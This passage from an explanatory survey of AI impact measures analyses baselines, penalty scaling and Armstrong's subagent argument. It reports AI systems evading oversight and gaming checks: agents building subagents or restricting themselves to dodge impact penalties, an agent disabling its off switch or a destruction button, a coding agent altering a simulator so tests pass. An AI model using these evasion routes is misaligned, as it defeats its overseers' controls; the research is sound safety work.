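| 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.5 | useful plan |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | catastrophic plan |

In this case, the catastrophic plan scores highest only when λ is below about 0.033. The guaranteed range is narrower because it has to hold for every set of plans that meets the assumptions.

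Knowing the range also resolves Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that a designer who gradually lowers λ might skip the safe values in one step. Here the top of the range is three times the bottom, so a designer who lowers λ by 10% at a time tries at least ten values inside it. The starting value must still be strict enough. As in 2018, Turner suggests using the impact of making one paperclip as the unit and allowing one more unit at each step.

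With the same utilities, the guarantee no longer holds if N is below about 3.3, because 1/N then exceeds 0.3. In the off-switch gridworld, N was only about 2, and a safe range existed only because finishing the task was worth the full utility of 1.

The result also assumes that the measure scores catastrophes correctly. If the agent can manipulate the baseline so that the catastrophic plan has an impact of 0.5 instead of 10, that plan becomes better than doing nothing once λ drops below 2, while the useful plan does so only below 0.7. A designer who starts with λ at 5 and carefully lowers it will then see the agent go straight from doing nothing to carrying out the catastrophic plan.

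### The cost of caution

In a forum discussion with Turner, one critic expected AUP to block most interesting plans, both useful and catastrophic. The critic thought that relaxing AUP enough to allow the useful plans would also allow the catastrophic ones. In terms of the theorem, this is a claim that N is too small.

Most people consider connecting to the internet trivial, but it greatly increases what an agent can do, and Turner agrees that AUP would penalise it. If ordinary work requires steps like this, useful plans also have a high impact and N shrinks. The gridworld and SafeLife studies measured rewards and side effects, which don't show what N would be for a capable agent in the real world. Krakovna thought the most informative next step was to test impact measures beyond gridworlds, for example on Atari games.

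### Distant harms, pigeons and cats

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can miss distant damage because its penalty depends only on the agent's own abilities. Turner presents this dependence as an advantage over relative reachability. He compares rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach with ruining the Earth except for what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum impact score, because the universe's old states are now out of reach. Attainable utility gives ruining the Earth the higher score, because that person can do much less afterward.

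He considers the missed damage acceptable because he separates preventing catastrophic gains in power from preventing ordinary damage. Distance matters less for the first task because power is a property of the agent itself. He considers the second task hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent.

The researcher Koen Holtman argued the point about ordinary damage using the example of a choice between driving over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about how these compare. He asked whether Krakovna and Turner really thought they could reproduce those views by adjusting constants in a formula based on lost options.

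Krakovna had argued that hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than scaring away a pigeon, so a measure of options can tell the two apart. In reply to Holtman, she said she wanted to use as little knowledge of human values as possible, but designers probably couldn't avoid using some. An agent might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world, and use it to weight the auxiliary goals. Turner agreed that the choice between pigeons and cats depends on values and that a full solution for ordinary side effects would need to include them, but he maintained that a clean solution to power-seeking would not.

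Holtman answered that learning doesn't make a measure value-free. If the owner presses a button whenever something bad happens, the measure draws on everything the owner knows about good and bad. Krakovna had already said that neutrality matters little in itself. She wanted an impact measure to be easier to design than a complete account of human values, and a measure that uses some of those values could still be easier. By the end, the three disagreed mainly about catastrophic power. Holtman thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic when agents with different goals compete, and that researchers therefore need to model the power of several parties. Turner thought it should be enough if the AI didn't gain much power itself.

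### Chaotic worlds

In reply to the problem of chaotic worlds, Turner argues that an AUP agent considers only its own abilities, so it doesn't have to work out which distant events it is responsible for. Krakovna thought this could work with well-chosen goals. If one goal rewards the presence of vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve in every possible future, even though no two futures contain the same states. If the goals were about air molecules, chance differences would outweigh the effect of the broken vase.

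She also considered excusing the agent from effects that are hard to predict, as people excuse one another. But the agent might then cause such effects deliberately.

### Reward is not the agent's goal

Turner's posts on impact treated a reward function as a specification of what an agent wants. He later added a warning to the posts, and now considers this view a serious misconception. During training, reward strengthens some of the agent's tendencies and weakens others, and the resulting agent may not be trying to obtain reward.

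This weakens the case for AUP in systems that learn. The result on λ describes an agent that compares plans and picks the one with the highest total, and a trained network may not do this. A penalty during training may still make the network more cautious, as it did in SafeLife, but that is an experimental finding and doesn't follow from what an optimal agent would do. The warning also weakens the argument that these systems are dangerous, because the catastrophic convergence conjecture is about optimal policies too. Both arguments apply more directly to a planner that explicitly maximises its reward minus the penalty.

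### Measuring people's power instead

A designer worried that people will lose power could measure their power directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI whose only objective is to increase and fairly distribute human power over the long term. They note that AUP and relative reachability measure what an action makes impossible for the agent, not for people.

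For each person h and each goal g that the person might have, they define a capability C between 0 and 1, which is the discounted probability that h would achieve g. They combine these into individual power:

I(h) = log₂ Σ C(h, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. The parameter ζ is above 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles, and the suggested value is 2. A person who can achieve any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power. If each attempt has only a 50% chance of success, the sum is 4 · 0.5² = 1 and the person has 0 bits.

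They then combine the power of everyone alive at a given time:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I(h))

This sum runs over people, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one person has all 4 bits and the other has none, P falls to about −0.09. In the settlement example, the former owner's loss now counts directly. Distant harm also counts, provided the AI can predict how it affects what people there can do.

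This objective requires the AI to know only what people might want, not what they actually want. But it also requires a model of how people behave given each goal, and a rule for who counts as a person. The AI steers towards states with more human power, so the objective needs no comparison with inaction. Heitzig and Potham mention using the measure as a constraint on another task, so that human power never falls below its initial level. That would bring back a starting-state baseline, and they warn that there might be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

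Some of the behaviour the paper predicts is attractive. With one set of parameters, including a 10% chance that a person gives the wrong order, the AI asks for one confirmation before acting. It usually lets people pause it. But for most parameter values it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. It might create false beliefs if these helped people cooperate. It might also do research that only it can understand and so gain more power than the people it serves. A penalty on the AI's own power would discourage that research, which suggests that designers might want to measure both the AI's power and people's. The paper contains proofs and informal predictions but no experiments, and it calls for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

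### Limited capability and imperfect goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concerns the wider hope that an AI with an incomplete description of human values can still be safe. It studies an agent that optimises a fixed "proxy" reward, which only approximates what the designer wants. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

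They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which lies between the low value of optimising an arbitrary reward and the higher value of a simple or random policy. For a very capable agent to stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) · D

Here p is the highest average probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of optimising an arbitrary reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the total is impractically large, because describing one outcome might take terabytes of data and the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones are unattainable.

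That conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. With p at one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the arbitrary reward (including the paper's allowance for variance), D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A designer could easily supply that much, roughly 300 kilobytes, but the bound is only a minimum and more might be needed. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this assumption for groups of outcomes with identical value.

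The theorem doesn't directly cover AUP, because it assumes the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. An AUP agent calculates its penalty from what it can do in its particular environment.

Their more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that an agent with limited capability can do better than the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. The agent earns proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from such harmless policies. However little information the designer provides, some combination of proxy and capability limit achieves this, as long as some of those harmless policies are better than others.

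This resembles an impact penalty, since both hold an agent close to a harmless default. But Marklund and colleagues measure how much the agent's choice of policy has changed, rather than how much the world has changed, so an agent could stay close to its default policy and still press one button with enormous consequences. Marklund and colleagues also prove only that a suitable limit exists. To find it without trying a dangerous setting first, a designer would still need something like Turner's N, a known gap between the effects of useful plans and those of catastrophic ones.

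## How an agent's earlier actions become the default

Turner's argument for a safe range of λ depends on a measure that gives harmful plans a high score. With the stepwise inaction baseline, a harmful plan can avoid a high score even if the agent isn't trying to game the measure. This baseline replaces only the agent's last action with a no-op, so both outcomes being compared include the effects of everything the agent did earlier. A process that the agent started a moment ago then counts as something that would happen anyway.

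### A car at a red light

Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gave an example of this in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, at a time when researchers generally considered the stepwise baseline the best one available. In her example, an agent has to drive along a straight road from point A to point B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed, so a no-op moves it further along the road.

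| State | Situation | What follows from a no-op |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | The car is standing at A | It stays there |
| s₁ | The car is moving, the light ahead is red and a pedestrian is crossing | It runs the light and hits the pedestrian (s₂) |
| s₂ | The car is past the light and the pedestrian is hurt | It drives on (s₃) |
| s₄ | The car has stopped at the light | It stays there |
| s₅ | The car has set off again and the pedestrian is unhurt | It continues towards B |

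The designer wants the agent to go from s₀ to s₁, stop (s₄) and then set off again (s₅). In this example, the penalty uses inaction rollouts, scores a collision as 1 and counts no other effect of the journey.

At s₀, the rollout after accelerating includes the collision, while in the rollout after a no-op the car stays parked. The agent therefore receives a penalty of λ for accelerating, before anyone is hurt. At s₁, the no-op is to keep driving, so the two rollouts are identical and the penalty is zero. If the agent stops instead, the pedestrian is better off than in the default rollout. A losses-only penalty does not reward stopping, and a penalty on all changes adds another λ.

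Running the light reduces the agent's return by λ in total, and stopping reduces it by λ or 2λ plus the loss from the delay. Raising λ doesn't help, because above some value the agent never leaves A, and below that value it drives through the red light. The inaction baseline gives the right result here. It is a world in which the car is still at A and the pedestrian is unhurt, so running the light adds to the penalty and stopping does not.

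Krakovna and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent going to the shop opens a door and the wind comes in and breaks a vase. The stepwise penalty applies to opening the door, which the agent has to do on every route to the shop. The penalty is therefore the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no influence on that choice. Vika's version leaves out the wind and mentions strangers who might walk in.

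Rollouts work when an agent drops a vase from a high building. Nothing the agent does later can save the vase, so the penalty should apply when it lets go. An agent that accelerates a car, however, can still brake. The rollout assumes it won't, so a careful driver is penalized for a collision that never happens.

In the post's comments, a reader asked whether an impact measure should distinguish a good default from a bad one, since killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing them. Vika replied that doing nothing is like never having been deployed, and that a death in the agent's absence is not part of its impact. This is a good defence of the inaction baseline, but it doesn't cover the stepwise baseline at s₁, where the agent has been deployed and has put the car in motion.

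Both examples are thought experiments. The full AUP agent had a perfect record in five gridworlds, but this is not evidence against the examples, because none of those worlds required the agent to undo something it had done on the way to its goal.

### Large effects in small steps

When each step resets the baseline, an agent in a static world can't reduce its total penalty by dividing a large change into many small ones, provided the penalties are simply added together. A no-op changes nothing in such a world, so the penalty for each step is the distance between the attainable utility before it and after it. By the triangle inequality, these distances add up to at least the direct distance between the starting and final values. An agent that raises its attainable utility from 10 to 20 receives one penalty of 10 if it does so at once, and ten penalties of 1 if it does so gradually. An indirect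 route produces a larger total. An agent that discounts later penalties can reduce its total slightly by postponing part of the change.

Turner and colleagues' gridworld formula gives a different result because it divides each penalty by the agent's current attainable utility. The same gain therefore adds a smaller penalty as the agent becomes more powerful. The following simplified calculation uses invented numbers and is not from their paper. It assumes a single auxiliary reward, a static world and no discounting of penalties.

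The change from 10 to 20 in one step costs 10/10, or 1.0λ. In ten equal steps it costs

λ · (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19) ≈ 0.72λ

With ever smaller steps, the total approaches λ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the final and initial values.

| Change in attainable utility | One step | Ten equal steps | Very many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 20 | 1.0λ | 0.72λ | 0.69λ |
| From 10 to 100 | 9.0λ | 2.77λ | 2.30λ |
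| From 20 to 10 | 0.5λ | 0.67λ | 0.69λ |

At the gridworld λ of 0.67, the penalty for doubling attainable utility is 0.67 in one step but totals 0.48 over ten. An agent that expected to gain 0.6 in task reward would therefore refuse to double its attainable utility at once, but would do it gradually. Splitting a gain into steps reduces the total penalty, by more for larger gains, while splitting a loss increases it. This asymmetry is awkward for AUP, which penalises gains because they can increase the agent's power.

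A designer can remove the discount by dividing by a fixed number, as the SafeLife version did with the number of auxiliary rewards. But λ then depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and the scale was meant to remove that dependence.

The triangle-inequality argument also requires a static world. If the world changes on its own, changes during a no-op are not penalised, so the penalties for individual steps no longer add up to the whole distance. The car, for example, travels the entire road after a single penalised action. In such a world the designer has to rely on rollouts, which have the fault shown in the red-light example.

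### An agent that restricts itself

The plain sum penalizes an agent too heavily for going somewhere and coming back. According to Armstrong (2020), *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, this gives the agent a reason to limit its later choices. The post defines an agent as time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict what it can do later. Such an agent can lose reward to its environment and get nothing in return.

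In this example, a robot in a gridworld earns a reward for standing on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button, which is not part of the robot's task. The direct route to the blue button is eight steps long. It starts seven squares from the red button, passes within three squares of it, and ends seven squares away.

The red button has a value of γⁿ from n squares away, because the robot needs n steps to reach it. Moving one square closer therefore incurs a penalty of γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ. The penalties for the approach add up to γ³ − γ⁷, because the intermediate terms cancel, and the retreat adds the same amount. With invented values of γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and a task reward of 1, the penalties total 0.50, while the task reward, discounted over eight steps, is 0.43, so the robot does better by staying where it is.

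Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 14 turns, with no loss of reward except the impact penalty. The last step onto the red button is a step south, so the robot can't get there before turn 15. The attainable utility for the red button immediately falls from 0.9⁷ to 0.9¹⁵, for a penalty of 0.27. After that, the robot can walk past the button without further penalty, because its distance from the button no longer affects how soon it could press it. Its total is now 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16, so it makes the trip.

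The block prevents only moves the robot would never have made, so the walk to the blue button and its effects on the world are the same with or without the block. But the block lowers the penalty, which measures what the robot could have done, and the lower penalty is enough to make the robot set off.

Such a restriction can be useful. In the red-light example, the agent at s₀ would benefit from fitting an automatic brake, because the rollout after accelerating would then end with a stationary car. Once it is moving at s₁, the agent has no reason to brake by itself. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted another benign case, in which an agent keeps its penalty low by becoming more capable in a narrow way instead of gaining power in general.

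Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to attainable utility rather than to the stepwise reset. Attainable utility depends on the best policy available to the agent, and therefore on which actions it has. A penalty that compared only features of the two states, such as whether a vase is whole, would be an ordinary reward function of the previous and present states, and the agent could not lower it by removing options it didn't intend to use. The problem also occurs with the starting-state and inaction baselines, which compare the robot with one that stayed seven squares from the red button. The robot therefore gains by making sure that it can never reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

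A commenter on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* questions whether such a "free action" exists, and whether an agent can, for instance, break its own legs if the model of its possible actions doesn't include that. Armstrong partly anticipates the objection in his post. A designer can keep "south" on the list of actions and add a state in which it has the same effect as a no-op. The agent is then formally consistent, since it never removes an action, but it still moves itself into the state where "south" does nothing. The objection still matters because the reduction in the penalty may not be worth it if the restriction takes several turns or does real damage.

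### Delayed effects against offsetting

Under the stepwise baseline, all of an agent's past actions count as settled, whether or not the agent ought to reverse them. This stops the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, but it also makes the baseline fail at the red light, where the agent's acceleration counts as settled. Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

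Each of the three baselines fails a different test:

| Baseline | Does the agent leave the sushi alone? | Does the rescued vase stay rescued? | Does the agent close the door and stop at the light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | yes | usually not | yes |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | yes | yes | no |

The entry is "usually not" because the result in the Vase experiment depended on the deviation measure. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off, but it is a poor alternative because it can lead an agent to take food from people to keep the world unchanged. Most proposed fixes therefore start from the inaction baseline and try to stop the agent from undoing its task.

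### Rewarding the task only while it stays done

Krakovna and colleagues' preferred fix rewards the agent at every step in which the vase is whole. Krakovna defends using the task reward for this because, although a designer can't be expected to list everything the agent should not do, the intended result of the task is part of what it should do. The task reward already has to outweigh the penalty for any impact the task requires, and under this fix it must continue to do so after the task is complete.

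The repair works only if the designer can recognise every state in which the task is done. Lindner and colleagues object, among other things, that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Suppose, for example, that the car earns r for every step it spends at B, and that stopping at the light delays it by two steps, so it loses 2r in reward. Under the inaction baseline, a collision adds a penalty p at every remaining step, so with N steps left the agent stops only if Np is greater than 2r.

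The penalty p has to be above 0.1r with 20 steps left, and above r with two steps left. But r must exceed the per-step penalty for having finished the task, or the agent will undo it. If the finished task and the collision have the same impact score, p must be below r to keep the agent from undoing the task and, near the end of the episode, above r to penalize the collision enough, so no value of λ works. The repair works best when the agent has many steps left in which to incur the penalty, and when the harm scores much higher than the task.

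### Restarting the baseline at each reward

If the designer can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The agent's effects are then measured against a world in which it has done nothing since its last reward. This baseline keeps changing after the restart, because the belts in it keep running and the people keep acting. Freezing it at the rewarded state would turn it into a starting-state baseline and bring back interference.

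In theory, this repair passes every test in the table. The agent earns its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, so from then on the baseline contains a rescued vase. The driver earns no reward before reaching B, so the pedestrian is still unhurt in the driver's baseline. Likewise, the shopper earns none before reaching the shop, so the door is still closed in the shopper's baseline. The person at the sushi belt gets to eat in both the baseline and the actual outcome.

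Vika's proposal depends on rewards being rare and marking real completion, so it excludes the small progress rewards that designers often add to speed up learning. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step. The result is the stepwise baseline, with its fault of treating the agent's earlier actions as the default. The designer also has to run inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed harm.

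Restarting the baseline also gives the agent some control over it. Under the inaction baseline, a broken vase adds to the penalty at every remaining step. Once the baseline restarts, it includes the broken vase, so the penalty for the vase stops. An agent with several small tasks would therefore have a reason to collect the next reward soon after causing damage, and no reason to repair the damage afterwards. A one-off penalty at the restart could make up for this, but it would have to be as large as the total of the later penalties it replaces.

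### Sampling one baseline state

The remaining repair addresses a practical weakness of the inaction baseline. Ordinary learning methods such as Q-learning assume the Markov property, which means the reward depends on the present situation and not on how the agent got there. The stepwise baseline has this property because it can be computed from the previous state alone, but the inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed since the start.

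Vika proposes using a random state from the inaction rollout that begins at the starting state as the baseline. This needs only a model of what no-ops do, but a single state can't represent a world that changes. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the person eats the sushi at step 5. In about a quarter of the possible draws, the sushi is still uneaten, so a losses-only penalty would count the missing sushi against the agent. In the Sushi world, the agent lost no reward by interfering, so even a small penalty was enough to make it interfere. In a world without chance events, the designer could instead add a step counter to the state, which restores the Markov property without this problem.

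The alternative is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction. Vika explained in a reply that the designer could pick a random number of steps, run both policies for that long and compare the resulting states. This requires a complete model of the environment, because the agent's policy can use any action. This method gives the driver a fair penalty, because a policy that stops at the light produces a rollout without a collision.

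However, it works only if the agent keeps to the policy. At s₁ the penalty is in the past and only the task reward remains, so an agent that chooses again there will run the light. Q-learning would make this choice because it evaluates each state by the rewards still to come. The agent is time-inconsistent, since at s₀ it prefers to stop at the light but at s₁ it no longer does.

### Other defaults

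A commenter on the post suggested comparing both options with the present state. In s₁, hitting a pedestrian changes the world far more than braking does, so the agent would brake. The commenter was less sure about the door. Turner replied that he often came back to this baseline, but that it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. An agent that could stay on loses nearly all its attainable utility if it lets someone switch it off, so the penalty for accepting shutdown is very large.

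Turner also suggested training a less capable policy to represent what should normally happen, and using it in place of the no-op at each step. If that policy can drive, it brakes at the red light, so an agent that runs the light deviates from the default and incurs a separate penalty for doing so. But the designer needs such a policy for every kind of situation the agent might create, including ones the weaker policy would never have got into.

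## Subagents and self-imposed limits

An attainable-utility penalty measures the abilities of one particular agent, whichever baseline the designer picks. Armstrong objects that the agent can build a second machine and let that machine gain power, while the agent itself stays as weak as before. He developed the argument in a series of forum posts in February 2020 and collected it in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

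### A second robot

Armstrong again uses a gridworld in which a robot's task is to reach a blue button and the only auxiliary reward is for reaching a red one. Each button now gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto it. On each turn the robot can move one square, do nothing, speak, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. It can assemble three loose parts within its reach into a subagent, a second robot with the same abilities.

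The robot starts eight steps from the red button, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, its attainable utility for that button is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The short route to the blue button takes nine turns but passes within one step of the red button. A 28-turn detour keeps it at least eight steps from the red button. If λ is high and the penalty covers gains in attainable utility, the robot takes the detour.

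If the robot assembles the subagent and sends it along the short route, the subagent comes within one step of the red button and could press it next turn. But the penalty depends on what the robot itself could achieve if it pursued the red button, and the robot is still at its starting square.

| Situation | Robot's attainable utility for the red button | Penalty for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays at the start | 0.43 | 0 |
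| The robot walks to one step from the red button | 0.90 | 0.47λ |
| The subagent walks there and the robot stays at the start | 0.43 | 0 |

The robot also does better at its task by building a subagent. The detour is worth 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05, while five turns of building and nine of walking are worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Building the subagent is better than the detour as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

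Being close to a red button is harmless in itself. Armstrong gives an example with more at stake in an *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful. A robot walks down a corridor lined with squares that permanently give anyone who steps on them the ability to teleport. The robot can't reach the auxiliary button without teleporting, so the penalty makes it zigzag to stay two moves away from every such square. Its subagent walks straight onto one of the squares and teleports to the goal.

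A designer might try to add the subagent's own attainable utility to the penalty. That requires a rule for recognising subagents, which Armstrong considers a very hard problem. The subagent could be a mindless machine that only moves straight ahead, or even a boulder that the robot sets rolling. The boulder's momentum fixes its path, so it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve if it decided to turn south. A subagent's program fixes its path in much the same way.

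The robot has to give up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed a shouted order to go south, the robot could get the red button pressed within one turn, so its attainable utility would rise to 0.90.

A commenter on Armstrong's post generalized this into a method for achieving an auxiliary goal without the penalty. The agent builds a subagent slightly worse at the goal than itself and releases it. The commenter thought the loophole existed because the formula doesn't distinguish subagents from people, and that a robust measure would have to incorporate detailed information about its surroundings, including who is responsible for what. For example, if a child breaks a vase, the parents' responsibility depends on the child's age. Turner disagreed. He considered responsibility a distraction and thought simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

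### Building it under the stepwise baseline

A no-op never incurs a penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline, so once the subagent is running, the robot can avoid further penalties by doing nothing, whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could trigger a penalty.

Armstrong's robot avoids this by building the subagent in a particular order. First it assembles the subagent's body without legs. The robot's best route to the red button is the same as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Then it installs a program that tells the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then carry out any plan the robot has chosen. It attaches the legs last. The robot could still set off for the red button itself, and the two-turn wait prevents the subagent from interfering.

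The robot has to write the program early and make it hard to change. If the subagent were nearly finished and its program not yet fixed, the robot could direct it at the red button, and that ability might raise the robot's attainable utility.

Armstrong also gave a general version of the argument for any set of auxiliary rewards. To separate the effect of having a subagent from the effect of building one, he assumed that the agent can build it in a single action. The subagent follows a special rule on its first turn:

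- If the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary reward, the subagent dismantles itself.
- Otherwise, the subagent gets on with the task.

The Q-value of an action for auxiliary reward i assumes that the agent pursues that reward from the next step onward. In that imagined future, the subagent dismantles itself and the world returns to what it would have been. Therefore

Qᵢ(s, build) = Qᵢ(s, ∅)

for every auxiliary reward, and the penalty is zero. In reality the agent pursues none of these rewards, so the subagent stays. It doesn't even need the ability to dismantle itself. It can help or hinder the agent by whatever amount keeps each attainable utility at its old value.

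This requires the subagent to know which goal the agent is pursuing. Armstrong thought the two could easily arrange a signal, since they are cooperating. The agent could signal its goal with its first move, or let the subagent inspect its internal state.

The weakness in the stepwise baseline also affects measures other than attainable utility. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure that uses this baseline, including Armstrong and Levinstein's, which compares billions of features of the world. The subagent can change any of those features while the agent takes no-ops.

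### What rollouts prevent

Rollouts extend the comparison into the future, so they might be expected to reveal what the subagent will do. *(In)action rollouts* points out that the policy used in a rollout doesn't have to be inaction. If it is some other policy, the subagent can take advantage of the difference. Armstrong gives it a program with two parts:

- While the agent follows the rollout policy, the subagent preserves the agent's attainable utility.
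- As soon as the agent does anything else, the subagent does as it likes.

The penalty calculation only covers futures in which the agent follows the rollout policy, so it shows no change. The real agent only takes no-ops, so the subagent is free the first time the rollout policy would have done something other than a no-op.

The trick fails if the rollout policy is also inaction, because the imagined future then matches the real one, and the subagent must preserve the agent's attainable utility in both. A commenter objected that this combination still differs from the inaction baseline, since the stepwise comparison branches again at every step. Armstrong replied that the two are equivalent here because the agent does nothing after building the subagent.

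The full AUP agent in the gridworld experiments had this protection only up to the ninth step of its plan, where its rollouts ended. A subagent that behaved well until then could do anything afterwards without affecting the penalty.

### What the inaction baseline still forbids

The inaction baseline compares every later state with the world in which the agent never acted, where its attainable utility for the red button is 0.43. The agent therefore can't avoid the penalty by standing still after it has acted, and the subagent has to keep the agent's attainable utility close to 0.43 until the episode ends.

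This rules out some plans. Suppose the red button blocks the short route, so any robot has to step on it to get through. As the subagent approaches the button, the robot could earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting. Its attainable utility rises from 0.48, when the subagent is seven steps away, to 1, and the penalty rises with it. At a high λ, the subagent has to take the long route.

Building a subagent can still be the best plan. The original world has a one-way door in front of the blue button, so a robot that goes through it can't return to the red button. Without the door, the end of the long route also counts as close to the red button, and the robot can't reach the blue button without a penalty. The subagent can reach it without a penalty because the robot stays where it is.

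The robot is penalized for becoming able to press the red button, but the subagent can gain that ability without a penalty as long as it doesn't press the button. Armstrong illustrates this with a different auxiliary reward, which a robot triggers by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can walk onto the button, stay for one extra turn to make the number even, and move on. The robot can't do the same without a penalty, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would choose an odd number.

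The same gap could matter outside a gridworld. If the auxiliary goal were to black out a city, the penalty would discourage an agent from taking control of the power station. A subagent that the agent did not control could take over the station without affecting the penalty, as long as it kept the city's power on.

### Lost power

Penalties on lost power are much harder to evade. For these penalties, Armstrong changes the layout so that the robot starts 15 steps from the red button, with an attainable utility of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The loose parts no longer include legs, so the robot has to give up its own to build a subagent that can walk.

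If the subagent is independent and never presses the red button, the robot's attainable utility falls to zero, because the robot can't reach the button or send the subagent to press it. If the subagent presses the button, this uses up the auxiliary reward, and the robot's attainable utility is zero from then on. The baseline stays at 0.21 in both cases, so the robot incurs a penalty.

A robot with an obedient subagent avoids the penalty. The robot can order the subagent to the red button, so it keeps its attainable utility even without legs. It then sends the subagent to the blue button and never orders it to the red one. The penalty still works as intended here, since it was meant to keep the robot able to press the red button.

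An agent and its subagent together can achieve at least as much as the agent could alone. A penalty that counts only losses is therefore no larger for the pair than for the agent, and if the agent has kept its options open, so has the pair.

AUP penalises both gains and losses in attainable utility, so the subagent must be obedient enough to prevent a loss but not helpful enough to cause a gain. In Armstrong's example, the robot is eight steps from the red button in the baseline and has given its legs to the subagent. The subagent stays within eight steps of the button and presses it when ordered, but always takes exactly eight turns, so from one step away it first waits for seven turns. The robot's attainable utility is then 0.9⁸ wherever the subagent stands within that distance. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries little cash but always has a bank card.

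With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent must strike this balance for each of them. Armstrong accepts that this creates many constraints, but answers that a capable agent also has many more possible actions, and that any useful work probably incurs some penalty anyway. The subagent therefore only has to bring the penalty below what the agent would incur by doing the work itself, not to zero.

One reader doubted that the constraints were as mild as Armstrong claimed. If simple subagents with a single goal are easier to build than general ones, an agent that uses its materials on a general subagent might become less able to pursue every auxiliary goal, and the penalty could rule out building one. Armstrong replied that the subagent has the same objective as its builder, including a penalty that still refers to the builder's abilities. The subagent can therefore grow while it strengthens or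 weakens the builder as needed. The reader pointed out that weakening the builder also incurs a penalty, unless the weakening is reversible. Neither had a calculation for a world with many auxiliary rewards.

In the extreme case, Armstrong imagines the agent sealed inside its own subagent. The subagent commits to obeying the agent in certain circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never speaks. The subagent is effectively the same agent with a weaker penalty.

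### Why AUP suffers more than relative reachability

Armstrong's tables in *Subagents and impact measures* separate penalties defined in terms of one agent's abilities, which he calls "indexical", from those that compare features of the world no matter who changes them. His results are:

| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to features of the world | neutralised | intact |
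| Losses of the agent's power | neutralised | intact |
| Gains in the agent's power | neutralised | mostly neutralised |

Relative reachability with the inaction baseline still penalises damage done through a subagent, because it counts only losses of reachability. If a subagent breaks a vase, the agent that built the subagent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so the penalty applies as usual. For AUP, Armstrong judges that an agent could probably build a suitable subagent and that this would mostly neutralise the penalty.

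The difference arises because AUP counts gains as well as losses, so a designer could protect it by counting only losses. But in the gridworld experiments, the agent using that version disabled its off switch, and the version also ignores the gains in power that Turner wants to prevent. The subagent argument is therefore a minor problem for impact measures meant to protect vases, provided the designer uses the inaction baseline and accepts the offsetting that comes with it, but a much bigger one for AUP as protection against a powerful agent.

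The evidence consists of hand-built examples and proofs that assume a suitable subagent is available. No trained agent in these examples discovered the strategy. Turner thought implementing the gridworld would be a good project for someone new to the field, and Krakovna believed Armstrong was already working on it.

### Limits without a subagent

An agent can exploit the same flaw by restricting itself, without building anything. In Armstrong's example, the robot makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then go straight past the red button to the blue one, and its attainable utility for the red button never rises.

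A penalty on gains does not penalize this. Under a penalty on all changes, a permanent block would reduce attainable utility from 0.43 to 0 and incur a penalty of 0.43λ. In the earlier example of time-inconsistency, the robot incurred a smaller penalty by blocking its southward moves for only 14 turns. The ideal restriction leaves every attainable utility at its baseline value. A subagent is well suited to this because it can react differently to each goal the agent might pursue, while a simple block affects all of them at once.

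### Turner's revised penalty

Turner agreed that an agent could make the formal measurement of its power stop matching what it can actually do, and he called this the main open problem in impact measurement. He published a revised penalty for very capable agents three days after Armstrong's full post.

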